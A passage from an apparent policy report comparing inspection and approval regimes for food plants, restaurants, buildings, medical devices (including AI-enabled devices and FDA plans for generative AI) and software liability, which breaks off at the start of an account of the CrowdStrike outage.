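Boar's Head disputes that the dirt inspectors recorded caused the listeria deaths. Its chief food safety officer, Natalie Dyenson, blamed specific problems with liverwurst equipment and production, according to The Independent's *Boar's Head plant reopens after listeria outbreak that killed 10 people*. FSIS said only that poor sanitation may have contributed. If Dyenson is right, the inspectors still failed, because they recorded visible dirt but missed the more dangerous fault.

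Boar's Head closed the plant in September 2024 and stopped making liverwurst for good. ABC News' *Boar's Head listeria outbreak is over with 10 dead and dozens sickened* reported that the company faced dozens of lawsuits. Genome matching gave the plaintiffs unusually good evidence of who was responsible. Several survivors later settled under agreements that stop them from speaking publicly, so other firms cannot easily learn what the outbreak cost.

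USDA allowed the plant to reopen in July 2025 on condition of further inspections and verification, according to Virginia Business (2026). The plant restarted limited production in February 2026 after replacing floors, drains and air filters, and the company voluntarily adopted a stricter method of *Listeria* control for most of its deli products. But The Independent reported dozens of new violations at another Boar's Head plant, in Petersburg, Virginia. In October 2025 an inspector there recorded the same fault for the fifth time in a month.

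USDA inspectors now check every ready-to-eat meat plant each week for specific warning signs, including leaks, broken floors and positive tests by the company. In October 2026 the department also announced more testing at deli counters (Beach, 2026, *USDA to expand testing at deli counters*).

### Do restaurant hygiene grades prevent illness?

Publishing inspection results lets customers avoid a dirty restaurant even if officials do not penalize it. Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a grade to display in January 1998. In 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores had risen by about 5%, diners had begun to respond to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness had fallen by about 20%. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho,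 Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the hospital finding in 61% of the debates over grading that it identified.

Jin and Leslie had used hospital data from 1995 to 1999. The idea behind their estimate was

effect = [ΔF(Los Angeles) − ΔF(rest of California)] − [ΔD(Los Angeles) − ΔD(rest of California)]

where ΔF is the change in the logarithm of food-borne admissions after grading began, and ΔD is the same change for other digestive disorders, such as ulcers. The second bracket removes anything that altered digestive admissions in Los Angeles generally. In 1998 food-borne admissions fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% in the rest of the state.

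Ho and colleagues extended the hospital records to 1983–2009 and added reported illnesses, which are far more numerous than hospitalizations. They found that a huge salmonella outbreak, apparently caused mainly by eggs from one ranch, had struck Southern California just before the original study period. Cases were already falling across the region when Los Angeles introduced restaurant grades. Neighboring Orange County had no such grades, but its salmonella rate fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles.

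Ho and colleagues then ran Jin and Leslie's model as if the rest of Southern California had introduced grading in 1998. None of those counties had changed its policy, but the model estimated a drop in food-borne admissions of about a quarter, much the same as in Los Angeles. The model also assumed that food-borne and other digestive admissions followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but one was falling and the other rising. When they corrected this and compared Los Angeles with its neighbours, the estimated effect of compulsory grades was zero. The margin of error was about a fifth in either direction, so a modest benefit remains possible.

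Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their original conclusion in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, a published reply with the same main title. They found a pronounced fall compared with central and Northern California, but no significant difference from the rest of Southern California. The comparison with Southern California is more informative because those counties had the same outbreak. It would hide a real benefit if grading in Los Angeles had also made nearby restaurants cleaner, but Ho and colleagues tested for this effect and found no significant evidence of it.

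They did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and diners' choices. But higher scores do not prove that kitchens are cleaner. *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho's earlier study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found that New York's inspectors differed so much that the city's grades were unreliable.

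## Buildings: plan approval, licensed professionals and staged inspection

A building inspector often gets only one chance to check something, while a health inspector who misses a warm refrigerator can find it on the next visit. The steel in a foundation, for example, is hidden once builders pour concrete over it. Building law therefore spreads its checks over the whole project, from the first full set of drawings until just before anyone moves in.

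### One building from drawings to occupation

Suppose a developer wants to build a four-storey block in an American city, with a shop on the ground floor and flats above. The technical rules probably come from the International Building Code. The International Code Council, an association of building officials and others in the trade, revises this model code every three years. Like the Food Code, it has no legal force until a state or city adopts it, usually with amendments.

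The code groups buildings by use, with flats, shops and theatres in different groups. The group largely determines how tall the building can be, how long its walls must resist fire and how many exits it needs. The developer therefore has to decide on the use before the architect can do much of the design.

An architect and a structural engineer, both with state licences, prepare the plans and put their seals on them. The city's building department compares the plans with the code, sends back a list of corrections and issues a permit once it is satisfied. If the design changes later, the developer has to submit revised drawings.

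Inspectors then visit at set stages. They check the foundation trenches and reinforcing steel before the concrete is poured, and the frame, pipes and wiring before plasterboard covers them. The contractor must leave the work exposed until an inspector passes it, and may have to tear out anything that covered it too early. For jobs that need closer watching than a city inspector has time for, such as welding structural steel, the owner must hire a specialist inspector, who also reports to the building department.

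After a final inspection the department issues a certificate of occupancy, which states the approved use. Nobody may normally move in without one.

Plan approval and inspections cover one building on one site. An identical block across the street needs its own permit and inspections, because the soil may be softer and a different crew will place the steel. (A similar permit for an AI agent would cover one customer's deployment, not the model.) American manufactured homes, which leave the factory on a permanent chassis, are regulated more like ordinary products. A federally approved agency reviews the design once, inspectors check production at the factory, and local officials deal mainly with how the home sits on its plot.

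When a building's use changes, the owner needs a new certificate, even if the structure stays the same. If a shop becomes a nightclub, for example, hundreds of people may have to find the exits in the dark, so the owner may have to add doors or sprinklers. But the building is reassessed only if the owner applies or somebody notices the change. In December 2016 a fire killed 36 people at a concert in the Ghost Ship, a building in Oakland, California, where artists lived and held events although the city had approved it only as a warehouse.

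### What a licensed professional adds

An American engineer typically needs an accredited degree, about four years of supervised work and two exams to qualify for a licence. The seal on the drawings identifies the engineer who took charge of the design. That engineer owes a duty of care, which generally means working as well as a reasonably competent engineer would, but does not guarantee that the building will stand. Insurance pays successful claims up to a limit, and clients commonly require it even where state law does not.

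The licence also gives engineers a reason to be careful, because losing it could take away years of future income, which they can't protect by winding up the company. In Shavell's formula, a firm with few assets has little reason to be careful, and a design practice may own little more than its computers.

In 1981 two suspended walkways collapsed in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. A change to the rods that held them up had doubled the load on a critical connection, and the engineers had approved the change without calculating its effect. Missouri later revoked the licences of the project engineer and the engineer who had sealed the plans. Licensing had not prevented the mistake, but the case gave other engineers a reason to check such changes.

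Economists have long doubted that licensing does much for quality in most trades. Morris Kleiner, a labour economist at the University of Minnesota, and Alan Krueger estimated in *The Prevalence and Effects of Occupational Licensing* (2010) that 29% of American workers needed a government licence in 2006, and that having one raised pay by about 15%, similar to the effect of union membership. In an earlier study of whether stricter licensing also improves the work, Kleiner and Robert Kudrle examined the dental records of new Air Force recruits from different states. Recruits from states with stricter licensing of dentists had no healthier teeth, although dentists in those states charged more.

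More recently, *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) studied a website where people hire tradespeople for home improvements. Customers responded more to a professional's reviews than to a badge showing that the site had verified a licence. The test, described in an earlier version of the paper, relied on differences in when the badge appeared that were unrelated to the quality of the work. Stricter state licensing was associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with higher customer satisfaction.

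Those findings are a good reason to doubt licences for painters, but they are weaker evidence against licensing structural engineers. A customer can judge a paint job the next day but can't tell whether a beam will fail in 30 years, and the people under the beam are rarely the ones who hired the engineer. The dental study is harder to discount because it measured health rather than satisfaction. However, every state licensed its dentists, so Kleiner and Kudrle could compare strict licensing only with lenient licensing, not with no licensing.

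### Storm losses under Florida's code

The evidence for building codes themselves is better. Hurricane Andrew destroyed 25,000 homes in 1992, damaged about four times as many and put 11 insurance companies out of business, according to The Journalist's Resource. The damage also showed that Florida's builders had used inadequate methods for decades. The state replaced its local codes with a single statewide code, which became law in 2001 and was among the strictest in the country.

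*Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code* (Simmons, Czajkowski and Done, 2018) used ten years of insurance payments to estimate the code's effect. The code cut windstorm losses by up to 72%. It saved $6 in losses for every $1 it added to construction costs, and the savings covered the added cost in about eight years. At that rate, assuming even savings and ignoring interest, a house would have to stand for about 48 years to save six times the added cost, so the ratio depends on new homes lasting a long time.

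The insurance data ran from 2001 to 2010, which included the destructive hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005. The code would save less in a quieter decade, but its return is large enough that it would probably still save more than it costs if storms were much rarer.

Florida's houses also meet the conditions under which Shavell expected regulation to work well. Buyers can't see how a builder fastened the roof to the walls, and the builder may have gone out of business by the time a hurricane hits. Houses in the same area face much the same wind, so a single standard suits most of them.

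Most of the reduction came from the statewide code itself, but losses also depended on how well local officials applied it. The International Code Council's *The Florida Building Code Story* attributes a further 15–25% reduction in losses to proper administration and enforcement, though the council earns money from model codes and has an interest in showing that they work.

### False tests and friendly inspectors at Grenfell Tower

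In June 2017 a fire that started in a fridge on the fourth floor of Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, spread to the cladding and quickly up the outside of the building, killing 72 people. BBC News' *Grenfell's 'path to disaster' that led to 72 deaths* reports that the cladding contained highly flammable polyethylene and was installed during a refurbishment that ended in 2016. The local council's inspectors had issued a completion certificate for the work.

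The Grenfell public inquiry, which finished in 2024, found "systematic dishonesty" among the manufacturers of the cladding and insulation. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, passed a large fire test in 2014 after adding fire-resistant boards to the test wall, then didn't mention the boards when it described the test to customers. Arconic, which made the cladding panels, knew that they burned far worse when bent into the box shape used on the tower, and withheld those results from the organisation that certified the panels. An inspector who asked for the paperwork could therefore have received misleading certificates.

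The inspectors also had conflicts of interest. A 1984 law opened building inspection in England to private firms, and for most projects the client can still choose between the council and a private company. According to the inquiry, private inspectors "had a commercial incentive to acquire and retain clients", and councils that competed with them for work came under similar pressure. Grenfell involved a different conflict, because council staff were checking the refurbishment of a tower the council owned. Returning all inspection to councils would not by itself remove that conflict.

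The government asked a panel under Judith Hackitt, an engineer who had led an earlier review of building safety, to examine the arrangement. The Building Control Independent Panel (2026) found that enforcement was rare and uneven. Private inspectors have no duty to enforce the rules. If they can't continue with a project, it goes back to the council, which may have too few staff to take it on. The panel concluded that nobody designing a system from scratch would let builders choose their own regulator, and recommended ending the choice in the long term. For now, it would let builders express a preference. The UK government's response to the *Building Control Independent Panel report* (2026) agreed with the panel about the problems but promised only to analyse the recommendations further.

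### England's approval points for tall buildings

Under the Building Safety Act 2022, developers of "higher-risk" buildings in England can no longer choose who checks their work, because a national Building Safety Regulator controls it. These buildings have at least seven storeys or are at least 18 metres high, and contain two or more homes, a hospital or a care home.

A project has to pass three "gateways". The first comes with the application for planning permission. At the second, before construction starts, the regulator checks that the design meets the building regulations and that the people in charge are competent. Building without this approval is a crime. The third comes at the end of the work, when the regulator decides whether to issue a completion certificate. A new residential block needs the certificate before the regulator can register it, and people cannot live there until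 it is registered.

The rules on changing approved plans are stricter than in most trades. The UK government's *Building control approval for higher-risk buildings* requires the client to follow the approved documents throughout and record every departure from them. If the client wants to make a major change, work on that part of the project must stop until the regulator agrees.

The guidance gives the regulator 12 weeks to decide on a new building and 8 weeks for work on an existing one, unless the applicant agrees to an extension. Imperial College London's *High Risk Building Gateways 1/2/3 (Regulator Approval)* gives 8 weeks for a completion certificate. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026) shows how long decisions took in the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026.

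| Decision | Target | Median time | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| New building or conversion | 12 weeks | 20 weeks | 95% |
| Repairing unsafe external walls | 8 weeks | 32 weeks | 93% |
| Internal work on an existing building | 8 weeks | 30 weeks | 91% |
| Completion certificate | 8 weeks | 21 weeks | 31 of 42 |

These figures are much better than in August 2025, when the median for a new building was 43 weeks and the regulator approved only 39% of applications, according to Housing Today (2026). That month a specialist "innovation unit" began handling new buildings, two months after ministers announced reforms to reduce the delays.

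The approval rates leave out applications that never reached a decision. From April to June 2026 the Building Safety Regulator (2026) decided 237 applications for internal work, while another 299 were invalid or withdrawn. The median times also cover only finished cases. On 1 November the regulator had 183 live applications for new buildings and conversions, and it had decided 42 in the previous 12 weeks. At that pace the queue would take a year to clear. Part of the queue came from developers rushing to apply before a new building levy took effect in October, so the backlog may ease.

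Internal work made up more than half of all decisions at the second gateway. It includes both major refurbishments and changes a resident wants to make to the layout of a flat. The regime applies because of the building's height and use, even when the job is small.

The wait for external repairs is the most troubling, because many of these projects replace the kind of cladding that made Grenfell dangerous. As with new drugs, delay also harms people, because residents have to live with the existing danger during the review. The regulator reported that applications from 2026 were taking 22 to 26 weeks, still around three times the target.

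It is too early to say how much the delays have improved safety. The regime began in 2023, and by November 2026 no new building that had passed the second gateway had reached final assessment at the third.

The government is changing the institutions again. In January 2026 the regulator became a separate body outside the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety authority. Ministers intend to turn it into a single regulator for construction, which will need a new law. They have also promised to license the main contractors on higher-risk buildings, but the UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) shows that they were still working out how.

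The government rejected the inquiry's recommendation that the construction regulator assess products and issue certificates itself, saying this would create a new conflict of interest. It proposed instead that private testing and certification bodies should need a licence from the regulator. Those bodies would still depend on manufacturers for business, so the licence would have to be valuable, and the risk of losing it high enough, to outweigh their wish to keep a customer.

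### When an approved building decays

A certificate of occupancy shows a building's condition when it opens. Champlain Towers South, a 12-storey block of flats in Surfside, near Miami, was completed in 1981. Miami-Dade County required structural recertification after 40 years, and the owners were preparing for it when much of the building collapsed in June 2021, killing 98 people.

Decay was only part of the problem. Federal investigators reported in 2023 that the pool deck, where they think the collapse probably began, had been weaker in places than the codes of its time required. Officials did not catch this during the original approval. Later, heavy planters and paving added to the load, and water corroded the steel.

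The county has since tightened its recertification programme, according to the International Code Council. A 2022 state law also requires a licensed engineer or architect to inspect the structure of condominium blocks of three or more storeys when they are 30 years old, or 25 in some places, and every ten years after that. England relies more on continuous duties. Whoever is responsible for an occupied high-rise block must keep a written safety case up to date and report serious structural or fire risks to the regulator.

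An earlier inspection might not have prevented the collapse of Champlain Towers South. In 2018 an engineer working for the owners' association reported major structural damage beneath the pool deck. The owners argued over a repair bill that grew to about $15m, and work on the damaged concrete had not begun when the building fell. Florida's new law therefore also limits the freedom of owners' associations to put off saving for structural repairs.

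## Medical devices: evidence matched to risk

A building permit covers one building, but a medical device maker can sell any number of copies of a device after a single review. That review requires more evidence for devices that could do more harm. The FDA, which regulates devices in the United States, lets companies sell a new tongue depressor without checking it first, but it expects clinical trials of a new type of heart valve.

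### How a stated purpose sets the risk class

US law divides devices into three classes. Class I contains low-risk products such as tongue depressors. Class II contains moderate-risk ones, including most scanners and the pumps that deliver drugs into a vein. Makers of Class II devices may have to meet "special controls", which are requirements for one type of device, such as a particular test or warning label. Class III is for devices that keep people alive or could do serious harm, such as pacemakers.

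A product counts as a device only if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect how the body works. The FDA judges this intent mainly from labels, advertising and other statements by the company. An app that photographs moles is probably not a device if the company sells it as a photo diary, but it is one if the company advertises that it can recognise skin cancer. Its class then depends on what people will do with the answer. Helping a dermatologist decide whether to take a biopsy is less risky than telling a patient not to see a dermatologist.

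A narrow purpose also makes the evidence manageable, because the maker of the cancer app can measure how many melanomas it misses. Ball doubted that anyone could yet write precise safety statements for a large AI model, and one reason is that such a model has no single purpose.

### Four routes to the American market

Most class I devices and some class II devices are exempt from review. Their makers generally still have to register with the FDA, list their products and report serious injuries.

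The usual route for other class II devices is the 510(k), named after a section of the law. The maker picks a "predicate", a device already legally on sale, and shows that the new one has the same intended purpose. If the technology differs, the maker must also show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. The evidence usually comes from laboratory tests rather than clinical trials. If the FDA agrees, it "clears" the device.

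The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older device, in a chain that can go back to products sold before the 1976 device law. Small differences can add up along the chain without anyone comparing the newest device with the oldest. DePuy's ASR XL metal hip reached American patients through a 510(k) without a clinical trial of the complete implant. The company recalled it worldwide in 2010 because too many patients needed another operation.

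A device with no predicate goes into class III automatically, however harmless it is. The De Novo route lets its maker ask for class I or II instead. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR through this route. IDx-DR is AI software that checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes without a specialist reading them. In a trial with 900 patients at ten clinics, the software detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly gave a negative result for 90% of the rest. A De Novo device can serve as the predicate for competitors' devices, which then need only a 510(k), so the first company bears costs that its competitors avoid.

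Class III devices normally need full premarket approval. The maker has to give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, nearly always with clinical data. The FDA also examines how the company makes the device and may consult a panel of outside experts.

| Route | Standard fee | Review goal | Share of listed devices, 2003–07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | None | None | 67% |
| 510(k) | $28,653 | 90 days | 31% |
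| De Novo | $191,020 | 150 days | 1% or less |
| Full approval | $636,732 | 180 days | 1% |

The fees come from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* and apply from October 2026 to September 2027. Small businesses pay a quarter of the standard fee. Most device firms also pay $13,785 a year to register each site. The review goals come from RAPath's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA VI)*. Companies often wait longer than these goals suggest, because the FDA doesn't count the time they spend answering its questions. The shares come from a 2009 GAO report on more than 50,000 devices. They are old, but the 510(k) is still the main route for devices that need review. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports that it is also the most common route among the roughly 1,600 AI-enabled devices the FDA had authorised by September 2026.

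The fees are a small part of the cost. In a 2010 survey by Josh Makower and colleagues, companies put the average cost of bringing a product to market at $31m with a 510(k) and $94m with full approval. Industry groups backed the survey, and the totals include development work that firms would do anyway.

Full approval also protects the maker from many lawsuits, because the US Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that it blocks most state-law claims that a device's design was unsafe. Patients hurt by a 510(k) device can usually still sue, because the Court had decided in 1996 that a review for similarity did not impose federal safety requirements that would block such claims. Shavell's low minimum standard worked only because firms also feared paying damages. Makers of class III devices have less reason to fear this, so the FDA's requirements have to be closer to the right level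 of care on their own.

### Private certifiers in Europe

In the EU, makers of most class I devices declare their own compliance. For higher classes (IIa, IIb and III), the maker hires a "notified body", usually a private company, to audit its factory and review its evidence. National authorities appoint and supervise these bodies, but no European authority plays the FDA's role for most devices. The FDA also lets accredited outside reviewers assess some 510(k) applications, but it makes the final decision itself.

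The arrangement resembles private building inspection in England, and it too has had a scandal. In 2010 French authorities found that Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. Its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, had audited the company for years without finding it, partly because the company hid the silicone before announced visits. The EU's current device regulation, applied since 2021, requires unannounced audits and more clinical evidence.

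That regulation has made certification slow. Notified bodies have commonly told the European Commission that a certificate takes 13 to 18 months. Supply shortages followed, and makers withdrew some critical devices, according to the Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). EU lawmakers have repeatedly let older devices stay on sale longer under their previous certificates, in many cases until the end of 2027 or 2028.

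In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of the EU's medical device rules that it expects to save €3.3bn a year (EU Reporter, *EU moves to fix failing medical and in vitro device rules*, 2025). Certificates would no longer expire after a fixed five years, and some devices would move to a lower risk class (Trevino, *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*). The trade association MedTech Europe (2026) argues that open-ended certificates would cut red tape without reducing safety.

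National governments broadly support the plan, but several worry about the combined effect of so many simplifications. Some also fear that lower fees for small manufacturers would leave notified bodies short of money. The Commission published an estimate of the savings but did no impact assessment, because it said the system's main features would stay the same. The European Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). It would then have to agree a final text with the governments.

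### Recalls and the routes that devices took

Recalls might show whether full approval is better than the 510(k) at screening out dangerous devices. In *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (2011), Diana Zuckerman, Paul Brown and Steven Nissen examined the 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA considered most serious, because the fault could cause grave injury or death, and checked how each device had reached the market. Eighty had gone through the 510(k), 21 had full approval, eight were exempt and four fitted none of these groups.

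Far more devices take the 510(k) route than other routes, so its 71% share of recalls, often cited as evidence that it is unsafe, does not show that on its own. Comparing the recalls with the GAO's figures roughly corrects for this difference.

| Route | Share of serious recalls, 2005–09 | Share of listed devices, 2003–07 | Recall share divided by device share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | 7% | 67% | 0.1 |
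| 510(k) | 71% | 31% | 2.3 |
| Full approval | 19% | 1% | 19 |

By this measure, fully approved devices were about eight times as likely as 510(k) devices to have a serious recall. The FDA requires full approval for pacemakers because a fault in one is much more likely to kill someone than a fault in a hearing aid, so the higher recall rate does not show that full approval is the more dangerous route. The measure also does not account for how many people use each product, which may be a hundred for one and a million for another.

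Recalls also depend on detection, so a company that monitors its products closely will find more faults to recall than a careless one. Some recalls follow manufacturing errors that no earlier review of the design could have caught. A fairer test would compare similar devices that took different routes, for example before and after the FDA moved a device type to another class.

Zuckerman and colleagues established that the 510(k) process allows many devices onto the market whose faults can kill, which is a reason to ask whether those devices are in the right class.

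Alexander Everhart and colleagues avoided part of the problem by comparing 510(k) devices only with each other. They used software to extract the predicates from the public documents on 35,176 devices cleared from 2003 to 2018 for *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices Receiving 510(k) Clearance* (2023). By the end of 2020, companies had recalled 11.4% of the devices for faults in the FDA's two more serious categories. Devices whose predicates had three or more recalls in progress were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled than devices whose predicates had none.

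Fewer than 1% of the devices had such predicates, so the margin of error is wide, from about 3 to 16 points. The new device may have inherited a flaw, or it may belong to a type that is hard to build well. Either would give a reviewer good reason to look harder at an application that relies on recalled devices.

Branden Lee and colleagues studied 950 AI-enabled devices in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. Most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical testing. The recalled devices made up 6% of the total, a smaller share than in Everhart's sample, but many of the AI devices had been on sale for only a short time. Publicly traded companies accounted for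 about half of the devices and more than 90% of the recalls. They may rush products to market, or they may have more customers to notice faults.

### Who reports injuries, and who does not

Manufacturers must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that would probably do so if it happened again. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries, but doctors and patients don't have to. The public can search these reports in a database called MAUDE. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates the FDA's accountability for AI devices as strong, partly because of this database.

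But MAUDE is a weak basis for measuring risk. It omits many injuries, several reports can describe the same event, and a report does not prove that the device was at fault. The database also lacks a count of devices in use, so nobody can calculate an injury rate from it. Until 2019 the FDA allowed some manufacturers to file summaries that it kept out of the public database. After Kaiser Health News exposed the practice, the agency released about 5.7 million of these reports.

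Reports often arrive late too. Everhart and colleagues examined more than four million manufacturer reports from 2019 to 2022 in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025). Companies filed 71% within 30 days of learning of the event and 9% after more than six months. Some of the rest had missing or invalid dates.

Failures of AI software are especially easy to miss. If a program and the radiologist both overlook a small tumour, the hospital may record a late diagnosis rather than a device malfunction. Performance can also decline without any single injury to report. 24x7's *FDA Seeks Public Comment on Real-World AI Medical Device Performance* describes the FDA's search for ways to detect this "drift", which can happen, for example, when clinical practice changes.

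### Updates agreed in advance

A company that changes a 510(k) device initially decides whether the change needs a new application. It must submit one if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change to the intended purpose. Otherwise the company records its reasoning and makes the change. The rules are tighter for Class III devices, for which a significant design change typically costs $95,510 in fees, and one that needs substantial new clinical data costs $509,386.

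These rules suit a metal implant better than AI software that its maker wants to retrain every few months. The FDA therefore accepts predetermined change control plans, which it reviews along with the device. The company lists the updates it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the risks. It can then release, without a new application, any update that follows the plan. The FDA accepted such plans as early as 2020, years before Congress gave it explicit authority to do so, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

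Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans and moves suspicious ones to the top of a radiologist's queue. Under its plan, the company may retrain the software twice a year on new scans of adults. It must test each version on 1,500 scans that it never uses for training, 500 of which show bleeding. To allow for chance, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval must be at least 90% for the share of bleeds caught and 88% for the share of healthy scans correctly not flagged.

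The next version catches 470 of the 500 bleeds, or 94%, with a confidence interval from about 92% to 96%. It also correctly does not flag 910 of the 1,000 healthy scans, or 91%, with a lower limit of about 89%. The company can release this update and keep the results on file. If the new version had caught only 455 bleeds, the company could not have released it under the plan despite the 91% score, because the lower limit would have been about 88.5%.

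Now suppose the company wants the software to declare some scans clear, so that no radiologist reads them. This falls outside the plan even if the model doesn't change. At present, if the software misses a bleed, a radiologist still reads the scan, only later, but under the new use nobody would look for the bleed. The company would need to submit a new application with evidence about that use.

Under plans of this kind, the regulator judges the test that every version must pass, rather than each version. These plans depend on the company running the test honestly and on the test scans continuing to resemble those of real patients. They also assume the company controls its own updates, which may not be true if it builds its product on another firm's AI model.

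### Generative AI and decision-support software in late 2026

The FDA has not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, according to MedTech Dive. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on how it might do so. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, according to the FDA's page on it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Comments closed on 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI* counted more than 500. Formal policy could take months or years, according to Covington.

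In the paper, the FDA ranks the risk of a software function by how much the software does by itself and how badly a wrong output could hurt someone. The software's role ranges from giving information, to recommending an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The agency has not decided how these levels of risk would correspond to the three existing classes.

Nobody can test every question a patient might type, so the FDA is considering an approach closer to how doctors qualify. A product would go through standard tests of clinical knowledge and safe behaviour, and the company would then check it on real patient cases or alongside working clinicians. The FDA would evaluate the finished product as patients or doctors will use it, not just the underlying model. The model's developer could voluntarily give the agency confidential information for device makers to rely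 on in their applications.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the agency has offered this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it. This trade would also depend on much better information than MAUDE now provides. A pilot programme called TEMPO already lets some companies collect data from real use without prior authorisation. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone.

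Change control is harder for these products. A device's behaviour can change when its model, prompts, safety filters or sources of information change (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The FDA asked how manufacturers could detect and respond to a supplier's updates, for example through contracts or technical controls. It also asked whether agents that plan and carry out several steps need additional oversight, but did not propose separate rules for them.

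Under a 2016 law, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, must support a health professional's decision, and must let that professional check the basis for its recommendation. In January 2026 the FDA also said it would ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a professional, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026).

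These boundaries affect what companies build. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI firms in medicine were keeping to administrative tools and other uses that need no review. Commercial chatbots are also outside the FDA's remit, although nearly a quarter of language-model users in a study in *JMIR Mental Health* said they had used one for their mental health. A company therefore needs the FDA's permission to sell a chatbot as a treatment for depression but not to sell a general assistant, even if depressed people use both in the same way.

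## Software: no permission needed, enforcement after harm

A company releases a general chatbot the same way it releases a spreadsheet or a payroll program, by putting it online for customers to use. No American or European authority reviews ordinary software before sale, and programmers need no licence to write it. A company needs approval only if its software does a job that a regulator already controls, such as steering an aircraft or reading a brain scan.

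Most software failures cause lost time or money rather than deaths, and the maker can often release a fix within days. A regulator that approved every version would have to review some products every week. Many versions and few serious accidents are among the conditions that favour enforcement after harm. Business customers seem well placed to sue because they know which program failed and who sold it, although the contract they accepted usually limits what they can recover.

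### What the contract takes away

Business software normally comes with a narrow warranty. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, told investors in June 2026 that it typically warrants that its cloud services will meet general industry standards and work broadly as its online documentation describes.

If the software does not meet that promise, the contract commonly excludes liability for "consequential" losses, such as the profit a shop loses while its tills are down. It caps liability for other losses, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. Large customers can negotiate a higher cap, particularly for data breaches, but small customers click to accept the standard terms.

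American courts generally enforce these terms between businesses. In *M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000), a bug in Timberline's software made a building contractor's bid $1.95m too low. Timberline had already sent a newer version to some other customers who had the same problem. The Washington Supreme Court still enforced the licence, which limited damages to the price of the software.

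In Shavell's formula, the most a firm can lose is its assets, A. A liability cap in a contract replaces A with a much smaller number, however rich the firm is. Suppose an outage would cost 1,000 customers $1m each, and their contracts cap the seller's liability at $50,000 each. Better testing would cost $2m a year and cut the annual chance of an outage from 1% to 0.5%. That would prevent $5m of expected harm a year but save the seller only $250,000 in expected damages. Avoiding lawsuits would not justify the cost of the tests for the seller, though the fear of losing customers might.

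There is a reasonable case for liability caps. The customer usually knows better than the seller what an hour offline would cost, and can keep backups or a second system. A seller liable for every loss would also charge more, so a shop with two computers could end up helping to pay for an airline's risk. The case is weaker when customers cannot see how the seller tests updates, and it does not apply to people who never signed the contract.

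### The economic loss rule

A customer with a bad contract might prefer to sue for negligence under tort law, which covers wrongs such as careless injury whether or not the parties have a contract. But the economic loss rule blocks many of these claims. Under this rule, a customer that has lost only money because a product or service failed generally has to rely on its contract.

If a faulty program makes a heater burn down a warehouse, the owner can usually sue in tort for the loss of the building, but usually can't if the program only stops the warehouse from shipping orders for a week. Courts have disagreed about whether erased data counts as damaged property.

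The economic loss rule stops customers from using tort law to shift a risk they accepted back to the seller, perhaps after getting a lower price for accepting it. A related rule blocks many claims by people outside the contract who lose money when somebody else's systems fail, because one accident can affect an almost unlimited number of businesses. States differ on the exceptions, which often include fraud and breach of a duty that exists independently of the contract.

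### The update that crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, monitors a customer's computers for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can observe other programs and block harmful ones. An error in the kernel can crash the whole computer, while an error in an ordinary program usually closes only that program.

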